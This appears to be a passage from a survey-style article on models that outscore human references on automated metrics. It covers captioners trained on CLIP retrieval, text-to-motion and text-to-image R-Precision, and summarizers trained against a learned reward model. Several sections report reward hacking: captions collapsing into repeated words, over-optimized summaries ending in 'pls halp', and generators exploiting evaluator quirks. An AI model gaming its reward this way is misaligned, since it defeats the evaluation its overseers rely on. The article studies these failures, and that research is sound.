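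| Pictures | Human captions | COCO captioner, before and after | Alt-text captioner, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 76.3 | 74.2 → 84.8 | 73.4 → 81.6 |
| Conceptual Captions (web alt-text) | 81.6 | 73.0 → 83.6 | 82.5 → 94.4 |
| Flickr | 88.7 | 65.9 → 79.4 | 76.7 → 87.8 |
| nocaps, unfamiliar objects | 87.7 | 73.9 → 82.5 | 73.6 → 88.7 |
| Concadia | 74.0 | 53.7 → 64.8 | 59.2 → 80.5 |

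Each captioner's captions scored higher than the human captions on the dataset it had trained on, by 8.5 points on COCO and 12.8 on alt-text. Human captions scored higher than both on Flickr.

The choice of reward made little difference. In a preliminary test on Flickr pictures, the log-probability reward reached 86.2%, and a reward for similarity between caption and picture, without distractors, reached 85.2%.

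Training on the test predictably raised the test score, so scores not used in training are more informative. The alt-text captioner's CIDEr score fell from 87 to 55 on alt-text but rose from 37 to 53 on COCO, whose human captions describe what is in the picture. The captioner had never seen a COCO caption, so it had moved from the style of alt-text towards plain description without being shown examples from COCO.

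### What people could do with the captions

Dessì and colleagues also tested whether the alt-text captioner's output helped people. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw ten pictures and a caption and clicked on the picture that matched best. Each of the 500 sets contained the right picture and nine of its close visual neighbours. The workers were right 42.8% of the time with the human captions, 36.2% with captions from the original ClipCap and 47.6% with captions from the retrieval-trained version.

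The lead over the human captions is 24 pictures out of 500. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Using the same 500 sets for every kind of caption may have made the comparison more precise than this suggests. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 11-point gain over the original ClipCap.

Alt-text is also a weak baseline for this task, because web authors wrote it for readers who could see the rest of the page and weren't asked to help a stranger find the picture among ten. One human caption was "digital art selected for the #", and the workers who saw it picked a different piece of digital art. The retrieval-trained caption for the same picture was "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Another human caption mentioned an amphitheatre that was outside the frame.

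A caption can be false and still lead people to the right picture. One caption from a retrieval-trained model wrongly described a cartoon avatar as a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for the worker to find the picture.

A year earlier, an overlapping team had found the same pattern in CLIP's scores but a very different one in people's. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) used 1,872 problems from ImageCoDe, a dataset in which the right picture and its nine distractors are frames from a single scene of a video. The human caption writers had seen all ten frames and were trying to tell them apart. ClipCap was given only the right frame and had no retrieval training. CLIP still found the right frame 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% with the human ones.

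ClipCap's captions were about half as long as the human ones and often wrong. For one frame it generated "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." That caption probably wouldn't help anyone pick the right frame out of ten.

Dessì and colleagues tested both kinds of caption on people, using 1,044 of the 1,872 problems. They took all 522 problems that CLIP had solved with ClipCap's caption and added 522 chosen at random from the rest. CLIP's accuracy with machine captions was therefore 50% in this sample by design, compared with 27.9% on the full set. If anything, this selection should have favored the machine captions, because it overrepresented those that had worked for CLIP. People still found the right frame only 12.8% of the time with machine captions, where guessing would give 10%, compared with 54.3% with human captions.

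The researchers replaced six participants who did unusually badly with the human captions. This probably raised the 54.3% a little, but it can't account for a gap of 41 points.

### Why the same score had opposite meanings

| | 2022 study | 2023 study, alt-text pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the human captions | Telling one frame from nine similar ones | Whatever the web page needed |
| Captioner | ClipCap without retrieval training | ClipCap trained on CLIP's choices |
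| Distractors for people | Nine frames from the same scene | Nine visually similar pictures |
| CLIP's accuracy, machine and human captions | 27.9% and 17.4% | 94.4% and 81.6% |
| People's accuracy, machine and human captions | 12.8% and 54.3% | 47.6% and 42.8% |

CLIP's accuracy was higher with machine captions in both studies, but only in 2023 did people agree. (CLIP's 2023 figures are for 100 random candidates, an easier test than the one people took.)

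The human captions from 2022 and 2023 had different purposes. The 2022 captions relied on small details, such as a hardly visible blue backpack, and on negation and comparison between frames. People can use captions like these, but CLIP was trained on ordinary web captions and mostly couldn't. Much of the machine captions' lead in 2022 therefore reflects CLIP's poor handling of good human captions. The 2023 human captions were uninformative, and both CLIP and people did better with a plain description.

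Retrieval training also made a difference, though it explains less than one might expect. With captions from the original ClipCap, which had no such training, people scored 36.2% on the web pictures, compared with 12.8% on the video frames. The frames were too alike for an eleven-word caption of the general scene to tell them apart. The training added 11 points, which turned a deficit against alt-text into a lead.

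In both studies, the captioner and the retriever also shared CLIP. This may explain how CLIP could use captions that gave people almost no information, though it can't explain why people's results differed between the studies. ClipCap builds its caption from CLIP's vector for the picture, so a tiny change in the vector can change the words. In 94% of the cases where neighbouring frames each served as the right answer, ClipCap wrote at least two different captions. CLIP then compared those captions with its own vectors for the frames, and the wording may have preserved some of the difference between them. When Dessì and colleagues left only the right frame and its two nearest neighbours, CLIP still chose correctly 48.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, but they could not explain how.

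As a partial check, the 2023 study also tested BLIP, a captioner that does not use CLIP's encoder. Retrieval training raised its P@1 too, from 75.1 to 80.8 on Flickr. Dessì and colleagues concluded that the gains did not come simply from using CLIP on both sides. That seems right for ordinary pictures, but the ImageCoDe results support it less well. Before retrieval training, BLIP's captions did much better than ClipCap's on Flickr (75.1 to 65.9) but worse on ImageCoDe (24.0 to 28.7). After training, BLIP scored 24.7 on ImageCoDe, the best ClipCap version 36.2, and human captions 22.3. Sharing CLIP's encoder seems to help a captioner specifically when the pictures are almost identical.

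The score of 36.2 was a record for ImageCoDe at the time. But nobody tested those captions on people, and the 2022 result is a good reason not to assume people would have found them useful.

### A second retriever with the same errors

The split between retrievers and people is older than CLIP. Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, trained a captioner on a mixture of CIDEr and a retrieval loss. Their retriever was a smaller network that had learned from COCO's own human captions. The loss added up two penalties:

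L = max [0.2 + s(I, c′) − s(I, c)]₊ + max [0.2 + s(I′, c) − s(I, c)]₊

Here s is the retriever's similarity score, I and c are a picture and its caption, and c′ and I′ are a caption and a picture that don't belong with them. The maximum selects the highest-scoring wrong match in the batch, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0. A caption therefore avoids the penalty only if its similarity score with its own picture is at least 0.2 higher than the score of any wrong match. The full reward was CIDEr − λL, so a larger λ put more weight on retrieval.

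They tested the captions on 1,000 pairs of similar pictures. The retriever and five workers each chose one picture from each pair. The last column below shows how often at least four of the five workers were right, which would happen 19% of the time if they guessed.

| Captions | Retriever | Second retriever | At least four of five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.3% | 74.1% | 82.4% |
| Trained on CIDEr only | 68.2% | 65.1% | 56.0% |
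| CIDEr and retrieval, λ = 1 | 72.6% | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| CIDEr and retrieval, λ = 10 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 64.6% |

Retrieval training made the model's captions more useful to people, raising their scores by almost 9 points at the higher setting. But the retriever scored those captions 5 points above the human ones, while people did 18 points better with the human captions. The human captioners had not seen the other picture or been told to be distinctive, but they had apparently mentioned what was unusual in their picture anyway, as the hydrant's captioner did.

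The second retriever had the same design but played no part in training the captioner. Luo and colleagues included it to check whether the captioner had learned the quirks of one particular retriever, and the near-identical scores suggested that it had not. But the second retriever, a held-out evaluator in the sense used earlier, also ranked the machine captions above the human ones. It had the same blind spot, presumably because networks with the same design and training data make many of the same mistakes.

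### Search engines and machine-written passages

ClipCap's advantage with CLIP in 2022 did not depend on retrieval training, so retrieval models may favour machine text in general. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this for web search in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They took two collections of human-written passages, one of scientific abstracts and one from Wikipedia, and had a language model rewrite each passage with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". Since the meaning should be unchanged, they treated each rewrite as relevant to the same questions as its original. When they searched the originals and rewrites together, neural search models tended to rank the rewrites higher, which they called source bias.

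Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result but disputed that it shows neural search is inherently biased. All four search models in their replication had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant, so they also examined models before that stage. One of these, Contriever, initially favoured the human versions on both collections. On the scientific abstracts, the gap in ranking quality for the top result, as a percentage of the average for the two sources, was 19.9 points in favour of the human versions before training on MS MARCO and 25.5 points in favour of the machine versions afterward. The passages were the same both times, so they alone can't explain the preference.

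*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 13 search models and 14 datasets. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, though some differences were small enough to be noise. General-purpose and unsupervised models gave mixed results. The machine passages were often shorter, but the preference remained after the researchers lengthened them.

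It is less clear why relevance labels would teach a model to prefer machine text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this preference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It argues that search models overrate predictable passages, and machine text is usually more predictable. Huang, Bi and colleagues found that the passages people had marked as relevant in MS MARCO were also more predictable than the rest, so a model could learn predictability as a shortcut for relevance. But when Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the search models' own encoders, it agreed with relevance at close to chance. And in the data from Huang, Bi and colleagues, the correlation between perplexity and a passage's score was never stronger than −0.033. Predictability may be part of the shortcut, but on these numbers it can't be a large part.

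Better evidence came from the models' vectors, where the average shift from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one pointed in a similar direction to the shift from a human passage to its machine rewrite. Removing the component along that direction from the vectors reduced the bias.

None of this carries over directly to captions, because CLIP was trained on images and web text, not on MS MARCO. The nearest evidence is about images. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that text-to-image retrieval models ranked AI-generated images above real ones that were no less relevant, and that adding AI images to the training data made this worse. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that language models that had to cite their sources could instead favour those labelled as human-written.

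### Pushing harder on the retrieval score

The machine captions discussed so far were English sentences, but a captioner rewarded only for CLIP's score can stop writing them. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) first trained a captioner on human captions in the usual way, then trained it to raise CLIPScore. CLIP ranked the right picture first for 42.5% of the resulting captions, compared with 29.5% for human captions. One caption, for a view of an airport, began with "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area" and ended in "motion position area motionn".

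To fix this, Cho and colleagues added a second reward, for grammar. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping and shuffling words, then trained CLIP's text encoder, with a small added network, to tell the damaged captions from the intact ones. With the grammar reward, the airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The retrieval score fell to 35.8%, still above that of the human captions.

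| Training | Right picture ranked first | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions, for comparison | 29.5% | – |
| Next-word prediction only | 21.8% | 110.3 |
| Then on CIDEr | 20.9% | 124.9 |
| Then on CLIPScore | 42.5% | 11.2 |
| Then on CLIPScore and grammar | 35.8% | 71.0 |

People preferred the repaired captions to those of the older CIDEr-trained captioner by 51% to 31%, with the rest ties, which is good evidence that the repaired captions were better. No one compared them with human captions, so the higher retrieval score is the only sign that they were better than those too, and the airport caption shows that this score can be weak evidence of quality.

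Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, saw the same collapse and counted the repetitions. In one of their set-ups, captions trained on CLIPScore repeated nearly 12 words each on average, compared with 1.4 after training on CIDEr. They point to earlier findings that CLIP treats a caption much like a bag of words, so that it matches the objects named but is not very sensitive to their order. If so, adding another "terminal window" doesn't lower the score and may raise it slightly. To fix this, they collected the captioner's own broken captions and trained the reward model to reject them, which reduced the repetitions to 2.7 words per caption.

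The captioners in the 2023 study may have stayed fluent because weak optimization pressure kept their captions close to human English. Dessì and colleagues used a very small learning rate, and their captioner's CIDEr score on COCO changed by only 3 points, while CLIPScore training changed the score of Cho and colleagues' captioner by 99. Dessì and colleagues credited the fluent captioner they had started from, but that explanation is less likely because Cho and colleagues also started from a trained captioner.

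Early work on retrieval rewards, including that of Luo and colleagues and *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), had guarded against this problem by also rewarding CIDEr. The captions were still sensitive to λ, the weight on retrieval. With λ = 10, one of Luo's captioners described a plane at dusk as "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset …", whereas with λ = 1 it wrote "a plane flying in the sky with a sunset".

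Fluent captions can still be wrong. *No Detail Left Behind* (Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi, 2024) reports that training a captioner to write captions that retrieve the original picture tends to make them less faithful and can lead the captioner to invent details. The reward depends on whether the retriever finds the picture, and a false detail need not prevent that, as with the avatar that wasn't a bird.

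Current systems use retrieval more indirectly. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) rewards a caption if the pictures it retrieves resemble the original, so the caption doesn't have to single out one picture. With this reward, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 12.3% on a measure of whether captions got objects' attributes right and by 20.4% on questions about how objects relate.

Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Cap*, consider rewards based on CLIP's similarity score still "highly susceptible to reward hacking" because CLIP is poor at representing how objects and attributes combine. To advise the captioner during training, they retrieve the descriptions of three similar pictures, then three descriptions similar to the caption it wrote. Content found only in the first set is probably missing from the caption, and content found only in the second may be invented. The captioner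 rewrites its caption using this advice and then trains on the reward for the new version. On one benchmark, this beat ordinary training with the same kinds of reward by an average of 8.6% on relations between objects.

The advice also tends to make captions more typical, because Jia and colleagues filter out noise by keeping only sentences that closely match at least two others among the retrieved descriptions. If only one similar picture has a rainbow in it, the advice won't mention the rainbow.

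## Generated movement that outscores motion capture

A text-to-motion system takes a sentence, such as "a person is doing a dance", and produces a few seconds of movement by a 3D skeleton. Researchers test these systems by checking whether a trained model can match the output to the right sentence. The human reference is a set of recordings of real people moving. Several systems now score higher than the recordings, but in a blind comparison from 2026 people preferred the recordings.

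Most of the results come from HumanML3D, a dataset of 14,616 clips lasting up to ten seconds, with about three descriptions per clip (44,970 in total). The clips come from AMASS, an archive of motion capture (recordings of how performers' joints move), and from another dataset, HumanAct12. Each clip shows a skeleton with 22 joints at 20 frames per second.

Generated movement is usually scored by R-Precision, which relies on an evaluator made of two networks. One network turns a movement clip into a vector, and the other does the same for a text description. The evaluator's developers trained both on the HumanML3D dataset so that a clip's vector lies close to the vector of its own description. To score a clip, the evaluator takes the clip's own description and 31 others and ranks them by their distance from the clip. R-Precision at rank 1 is the share of clips whose own description comes first.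 Guessing would give 1/32, or 0.031. Even an excellent evaluator would fall short of 1, because two of the 32 descriptions may fit the same clip.

### Scores above the recordings

*DiMo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists rank-1 scores for 16 generators, including the paper's own system, DiMo. Eight of them score higher than real recordings, which score only 0.511. The table shows most of those eight, plus the older MotionGPT.

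| Source of the movement | Own description ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| MotionGPT | 0.492 | 0.778 |
| Real recordings | 0.511 | 0.797 |
| MoMask | 0.521 | 0.807 |
| DiMo | 0.528 | 0.818 |
| ReMoMask | 0.531 | 0.813 |
| MoTe | 0.548 | 0.825 |
| MotionGPT-3 | 0.553 | 0.837 |
| LaMP | 0.557 | 0.843 |

Chen, Do and Kim (2026), in *Back to Raw Motion*, have since reached 0.615 with a system called RawMo.

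Generators do not beat recordings on every dataset. On KIT-ML, which has 3,911 clips, LaMP outscores the recordings 0.479 to 0.424. But on Motion-X the recordings score 0.510, and the best of the three generators that Zhang and colleagues tested scores 0.376. They had to retrain the two rival systems, which may have lowered those systems' scores, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

### What people chose

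Zhang and colleagues suspected that the evaluator simply recognized some kinds of movement more easily than others, so they ran a preference study. Raters read a sentence, watched two or three animations side by side and picked the one that matched the sentence best. The animations appeared in random order, without system names.

| Choice offered | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording or MotionGPT-3 | 200 | 74% to 26% |
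| Real recording or DiMo | 200 | 60% to 40% |
| MotionGPT, MotionGPT-3 or DiMo | 1,060 | 27.6%, 32.8% and 39.6% |

MotionGPT-3 has the highest R-Precision, followed by DiMo and then the real recordings. The raters ranked these three in the opposite order. MotionGPT came last in both rankings.

If the recordings and DiMo's animations were equally good, a split of 60–40 or wider would occur less than 1% of the time in 200 independent choices. But the team that built DiMo also ran the study, and the paper doesn't say who the raters were or how many took part. The result gives the team an excuse for DiMo's lower R-Precision, which is a reason to be cautious about DiMo's lead over MotionGPT-3. There is less reason to doubt the preference for real recordings, since it counted against DiMo too.

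The study showed raters no clips from MoMask, MoTe or LaMP, so it doesn't test whether human judgment supports those models' leads over real movement. The paper reports R-Precision for the whole test set but not for the clips that people watched. Raters were asked to judge only how well the movement matched the sentence, but some may have favored a recording because it moved more naturally.

### Why R-Precision looked sound in 2023

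Three years earlier, Voas, Huang and colleagues had found in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* (2023) that R-Precision agreed well with human ratings. They rendered movements from four generators and the real recordings as lifelike figures in a room. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 1,400 of these clips from 0 to 4 for naturalness and for faithfulness to the description, with three ratings per clip.

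When scores were averaged over each source, R-Precision correlated with faithfulness at 0.82 and with naturalness at 0.76. These figures count a clip as correct if its description is among the top five; the correlations were slightly lower at the usual thresholds. For single clips the correlations were about 0.04, partly because one clip can only score 0 or 1. The score is therefore almost useless for judging a particular animation.

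The correlation of 0.82 is based on only five sources, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about −0.2 to 0.99 by the standard formula. Voas and colleagues acknowledged that chance could have affected such results and warned that future generators might make different kinds of errors.

Even if the correlation was real, it is compatible with the DiMo study. The generators of 2023 mostly scored well below real movement, with MDM at 0.320, TM2T at 0.424 and MotionDiffuse at 0.491. In that range, a system that raised its score was usually also getting closer to the recordings. Above the recordings' own score of 0.511, any further increase moves a system's score away from theirs, and the 2023 study provides little evidence about that range. R-Precision can therefore still identify a weak system like MotionGPT while ranking stronger ones in the wrong order.

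### Why real movement scores so low

The descriptions may be part of the reason. For a real clip, somebody describes the movement after it is performed. "A person is doing a dance" fits thousands of dances, and the clip may show an unusual one. A generator starts from the description, so it can produce a movement that is clearly a dance. Its higher score would then be partly deserved, as a captioner's would be for beating careless alt-text.

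Some evidence suggests that the descriptions match the recordings only loosely. *RoleMotion* (2025), which introduces a rival dataset, reports a much closer match between text and movement in its own clips than in HumanML3D's, although its developers trained the evaluator that produced this result. *Spatial-Temporal Multi-Scale Quantization for Flexible Motion Generation* (2025) used a different evaluator, TMR, and counted a clip as a success if its similarity to the description exceeded 0.7. Only 30.5% of the real recordings passed, which could mean that many descriptions fit badly or that TMR often misses a good fit.

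Loose descriptions can't be the whole explanation, though. Raters in the DiMo study judged how well the movement matched the sentence, and they still chose the recordings in 60% and 74% of the comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the evaluator. It was trained on the same clips as the generators, so it may work best on movements that resemble those clips. A generator that has learned the usual way to kick will produce typical kicks, while a new performer may kick in a way that is rare in the training clips. The retrieval scores would then reflect a consensus effect. The preference study is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. A more direct check would be to score the real clips that the evaluator was trained on. If familiarity raises scores, those clips should score much higher than the test clips.

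The variety of a system's output gives a weaker hint that typical movements score best. MotionGPT-3 varies its output for a given sentence less than any other generator in the comparison, and it has one of the highest scores. But ReMoMask varies its output the most and still scores higher than the recordings.

Many generators also use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the sentence. The system makes one prediction with the sentence and one without it, then combines them:

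guided prediction = prediction without sentence + s × (prediction with sentence − prediction without sentence)

At s = 1 the sentence has its ordinary effect. At s = 3, which DiMo uses, the system moves three times as far in the direction the sentence suggests, which probably makes a kick easier to recognize. DiMo's R-Precision rose from 0.520 at s = 2 to 0.528 at s = 3, then stayed about level through s = 6. Since it was already above 0.511 at s = 2, raising s from 2 to 3 accounts for only about half of DiMo's small lead. The experiment did not include s = 1, so guidance may account for more of the lead than that.

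### An evaluator that ignores invisible features

The standard evaluator reads 263 numbers per frame, but software needs only 67 of them to draw the animation: four for the position and turning of the whole body, and three for each of the other 21 joints. The rest give joint rotations, velocities and whether the feet touch the ground. They largely repeat information in the 67, and a viewer never sees them.

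Meng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Diffusion for Text-Driven Human Motion Generation*, added noise to real recordings to see which numbers affected the evaluator's scores. Noise in the 67 visible numbers lowered R-Precision from 0.511 to 0.442, and noise in the others lowered it to 0.310. Entirely replacing the others with noise lowered it to 0.154, although the animation would have looked identical.

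They argue that this favors generators such as MoMask, which build a movement from a fixed set of learned pieces and so keep all 263 numbers consistent. They therefore trained a second evaluator with the same design and data, but using only the 67 visible numbers. Later papers report scores from both evaluators.

| Source of the movement | 263-number evaluator | 67-number evaluator |
|---|---|---|
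| Real recordings | 0.511 | about 0.502 |
| MoMask | 0.521 | 0.490 |
| MARDM | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| IRG-MotionLLM | 0.535 | 0.509 |
| SALAD | 0.581 | 0.552 |
| CMDM | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| RawMo | 0.615 | 0.584 |

The comparison by Meng and colleagues has no row for real recordings, so the 0.502 is a stand-in. It comes from real clips that their system, MARDM, compressed and then restored almost perfectly. The figure for the original recordings is probably about the same or slightly higher.

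On the 67-number evaluator, MoMask falls behind the recordings, MARDM is level with them and IRG-MotionLLM is barely ahead. The newest systems keep most of their lead. RawMo's, for example, shrinks from 0.104 to about 0.08. MoMask's drop is smaller than it looks, because the two scores come from different copies of the system. Its developers reported 0.521 on the standard evaluator, but the copy that Meng and colleagues retrained scored 0.508 there, which did not beat the recordings either.

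RawMo keeps its lead on the 67-number evaluator, but this does not prove that its movement is better. That evaluator removes one source of error, the invisible features, but has the same design and training clips as the standard one. If familiar movements score higher, they should do so on both. Luo and colleagues' second caption retriever had the same limitation, and it too ranked machine captions above human ones that people found more useful.

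### Training on the evaluator, or on something like it

Some developers train directly on the evaluator's output. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *IRG-MotionLLM*, rewarded their system for

r = −‖E(sentence) − E(movement)‖²

where E(sentence) and E(movement) are the vectors from the standard evaluator's own two networks. The reward is highest when the vectors coincide, which is very nearly what R-Precision measures. They also rewarded resemblance to the real clip. This stage of training raised R-Precision from 0.526 to 0.535 on the standard evaluator and from 0.503 to 0.509 on the 67-number one, so about two thirds of a small gain carried over. Meanwhile FID, a measure of how far generated movements as a group differ from real ones, worsened from 0.111 to 0.242 on the standard evaluator.

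Training with a reward from a network much like the evaluator doesn't always raise the score. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with DiMo, its R-Precision went from 0.528 to 0.526. They chose a different reward for the main version of DiMo, partly to keep training separate from evaluation.

Chen and colleagues trained their own pair of networks on the same dataset, then penalized RawMo whenever a movement's vector was not clearly closer to its own description than to the others in the batch. This is close to training on R-Precision with a different evaluator. Without the penalty, RawMo scores 0.583, still 0.072 above the recordings, so most of its lead comes from something else. The final version applies the penalty only when RawMo starts from very noisy input. Applying it throughout training raised the score to 0.620 but worsened FID on the 67-number evaluator from 0.028 to 0.049.

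### The same score for generated images

Image generators had outscored photographs in the same way several years earlier. *AttnGAN* (2017) introduced R-precision for images, computing it with 100 candidate captions and a pair of networks that its developers had also used to train the generator. Others adopted both the score and the networks. *Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training* (2019), for example, uses the same networks both for a training loss and to compute R-precision.

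*Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2019) also computed R-precision for real photographs, and every generator with an R-precision score beat them. In the paper's example, if the caption mentions a snowy hill and none of the other 99 captions mentions snow, a plain white background could be enough to match the image to its caption. As an alternative, the paper used an object detector to check whether the image contained the things named in the caption. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) recomputed R-precision with networks trained on a separate set of real pictures.

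| Images | R-precision, AttnGAN's networks | R-precision, separate networks | Named objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 68.6% | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| AttnGAN | 83.8% | – | 25.9% |
| DM-GAN | 91.9% | – | 33.4% |
| OP-GAN | 89.0% | 49.8% | 35.9% |
| CP-GAN | – | 59.1% | 77.0% |
| XMC-GAN | – | 71.0% | 50.9% |

OP-GAN, which builds on AttnGAN, went from scoring 20 points above the photographs to 20 points below them when the evaluator's networks changed. This is much stronger evidence of evaluator exploitation than anything in the motion results, where the two evaluators were trained on the same data.

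XMC-GAN still scored higher than the photographs on the separate networks, although the detector found far fewer of the named objects in its images. Like RawMo, it was trained to make each output match its own caption better than other captions, using different networks from the ones that scored it. A generator can apparently learn to produce outputs that are easy to retrieve, even for an evaluator that wasn't used in its training.

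A generator may also score higher because it shares part of a network with the evaluator. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's images scored higher than the original photographs on an R-precision test that used CLIP, and attributed this to the fact that Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to encode its prompts.

CP-GAN scored higher than the photographs on the object detector, so the detector was not a safe standard either. People ranked images from four generators, with no photographs included, by how well each image matched the caption. They ranked XMC-GAN's image first 74.1% of the time and CP-GAN's first less than 10% of the time.

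## Summaries trained on human preferences and the limits of their reward model

The evaluators for motion and images learned to match descriptions to clips or pictures, without any data on which outputs people liked. A reward model learns from people's choices between two outputs, so its high scores should be better evidence of quality.

The clearest test is still *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. It set the zero point of its reward model at the average score of the human summaries, so a positive score meant that a summary scored above the human average. People preferred the trained models' summaries to the human ones. But when the researchers optimized harder against the reward model, the predicted preference kept rising while the summaries got much worse.

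### From comparisons to a reward

The posts came from TL;DR, a dataset named after the label ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit users put on short summaries of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. To limit the effect of length, they used only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words).

They first trained a model to imitate the posters' summaries. Hired labelers then read pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one, which produced 64,832 comparisons over the course of the project. The reward model r learned to predict these choices by minimizing the average of

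loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the post, y₁ is the summary the labeler preferred and y₂ is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the reward model has given the labeler's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

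Only the difference between scores matters here, so the researchers shifted every score by the same amount to make the human references average zero. A summary that scores 1 should therefore beat an average-scoring reference 73% of the time.

In the last stage, a copy of the imitation model wrote summaries, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise this total:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

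Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to its summary, and π₀ is the probability that the original imitation model gives to the same text. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the imitation model. The average of the logarithm over the model's own summaries is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the main runs, β was 0.05. The larger of the two final models, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended at a divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7.

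Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on a single kind of summary, and it keeps the output close to the summaries the reward model was trained on.

### What the labelers preferred

In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred the summaries of the smaller final model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to the posters' own. A model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the posters won 43% of its comparisons.

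Labelers preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to the human references about 70% of the time, but the model's summaries tended to be longer. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted the labeler's choice from the source of each summary and the ratio of their lengths. They used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length, which was about 65%. In separate ratings from 1 to 7, 45% of the model's summaries got a perfect overall score, compared with 23% of the references.

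Careless labeling is an unlikely explanation. The researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. For comparisons, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. On the main test, labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time and with one another equally often. But the researchers had selected and trained the labelers to agree with them, so the win rates reflect the researchers' idea of a good summary.

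Labelers judged how well a summary would inform someone who never saw the post, which was not quite what the posters had in mind. One poster, whose landlord hadn't repaired a fridge for a month, put "I JUST WANT A COLD BEER!" in his summary. This is arguably fine on Reddit, but a labeler would rather see those words used for the facts.

Stiennon and colleagues considered paying for high-quality human summaries to train on, but it was too expensive, so the experiment included no careful human writers. The 65% result is good evidence that the model summarized posts better than Reddit users had, but much weaker evidence about how it would compare with someone paid to summarize them well.

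### What the reward model had learned

The researchers also tested the reward model directly. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and then other labelers and the reward model chose between the original and edited versions. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, for example by attributing a boyfriend's behavior to his girlfriend.

| The better choice | 6.7B reward model chose it | People chose it |
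|---|---|---|
| Improved summary, all edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Improved summary, when the edit made it longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Improved summary, when the edit made it shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Original summary over one with roles reversed | 97.4% | – |
| Post's title over the title repeated twice | 58.4% | – |

The reward model detected changes in meaning that would barely affect a word-overlap metric. It picked the right version almost every time when two people were swapped, even though most of the words stayed in place. It was nearly as good as people at recognizing improvements that added words but 10 points worse than people when the improvement removed words, which shows a bias toward length. (The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for these tests and puts the 10-point gap at 14.) It was also only a little better than chance at rejecting a title printed twice.

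Stiennon and colleagues also added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher 66% of the time. Most of the posts in its training data were about relationships, and many asked for advice, so a closing question was probably a sign of a faithful summary there. The 6.7B reward model mostly avoided this mistake.

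None of these errors did much harm while the summaries were ordinary, but a model that has learned to raise the score can exploit them.

### Past the peak

To see how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers trained a series of models against an earlier 1.3B version, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the references. Labelers liked the summaries more after a little optimization, but with further optimization their preference fell while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be worse according to the labelers.

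Training against this reward model with β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The most heavily optimized model in the series reached about 250. If its summaries used all 48 tokens, it gave each token about 180 times the probability that the starting model would have.

The over-optimized model's output was barely English. One poster wrote in his own summary that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's version began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight published examples include the words "negatively effecting" and end with a plea such as "pls halp", whether the post was about a landlord, a girlfriend or a lost job. The summaries are long and still convey the gist of each post. The pleas look like an exaggerated version of the unneeded "What should I do?".

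The main models avoided this partly because of the moderate penalty and partly because the final reward model had more training data. That data included over 8,000 comparisons by labelers between summaries from models optimized against the previous reward model, so it covered some of the text that optimization tends to produce.

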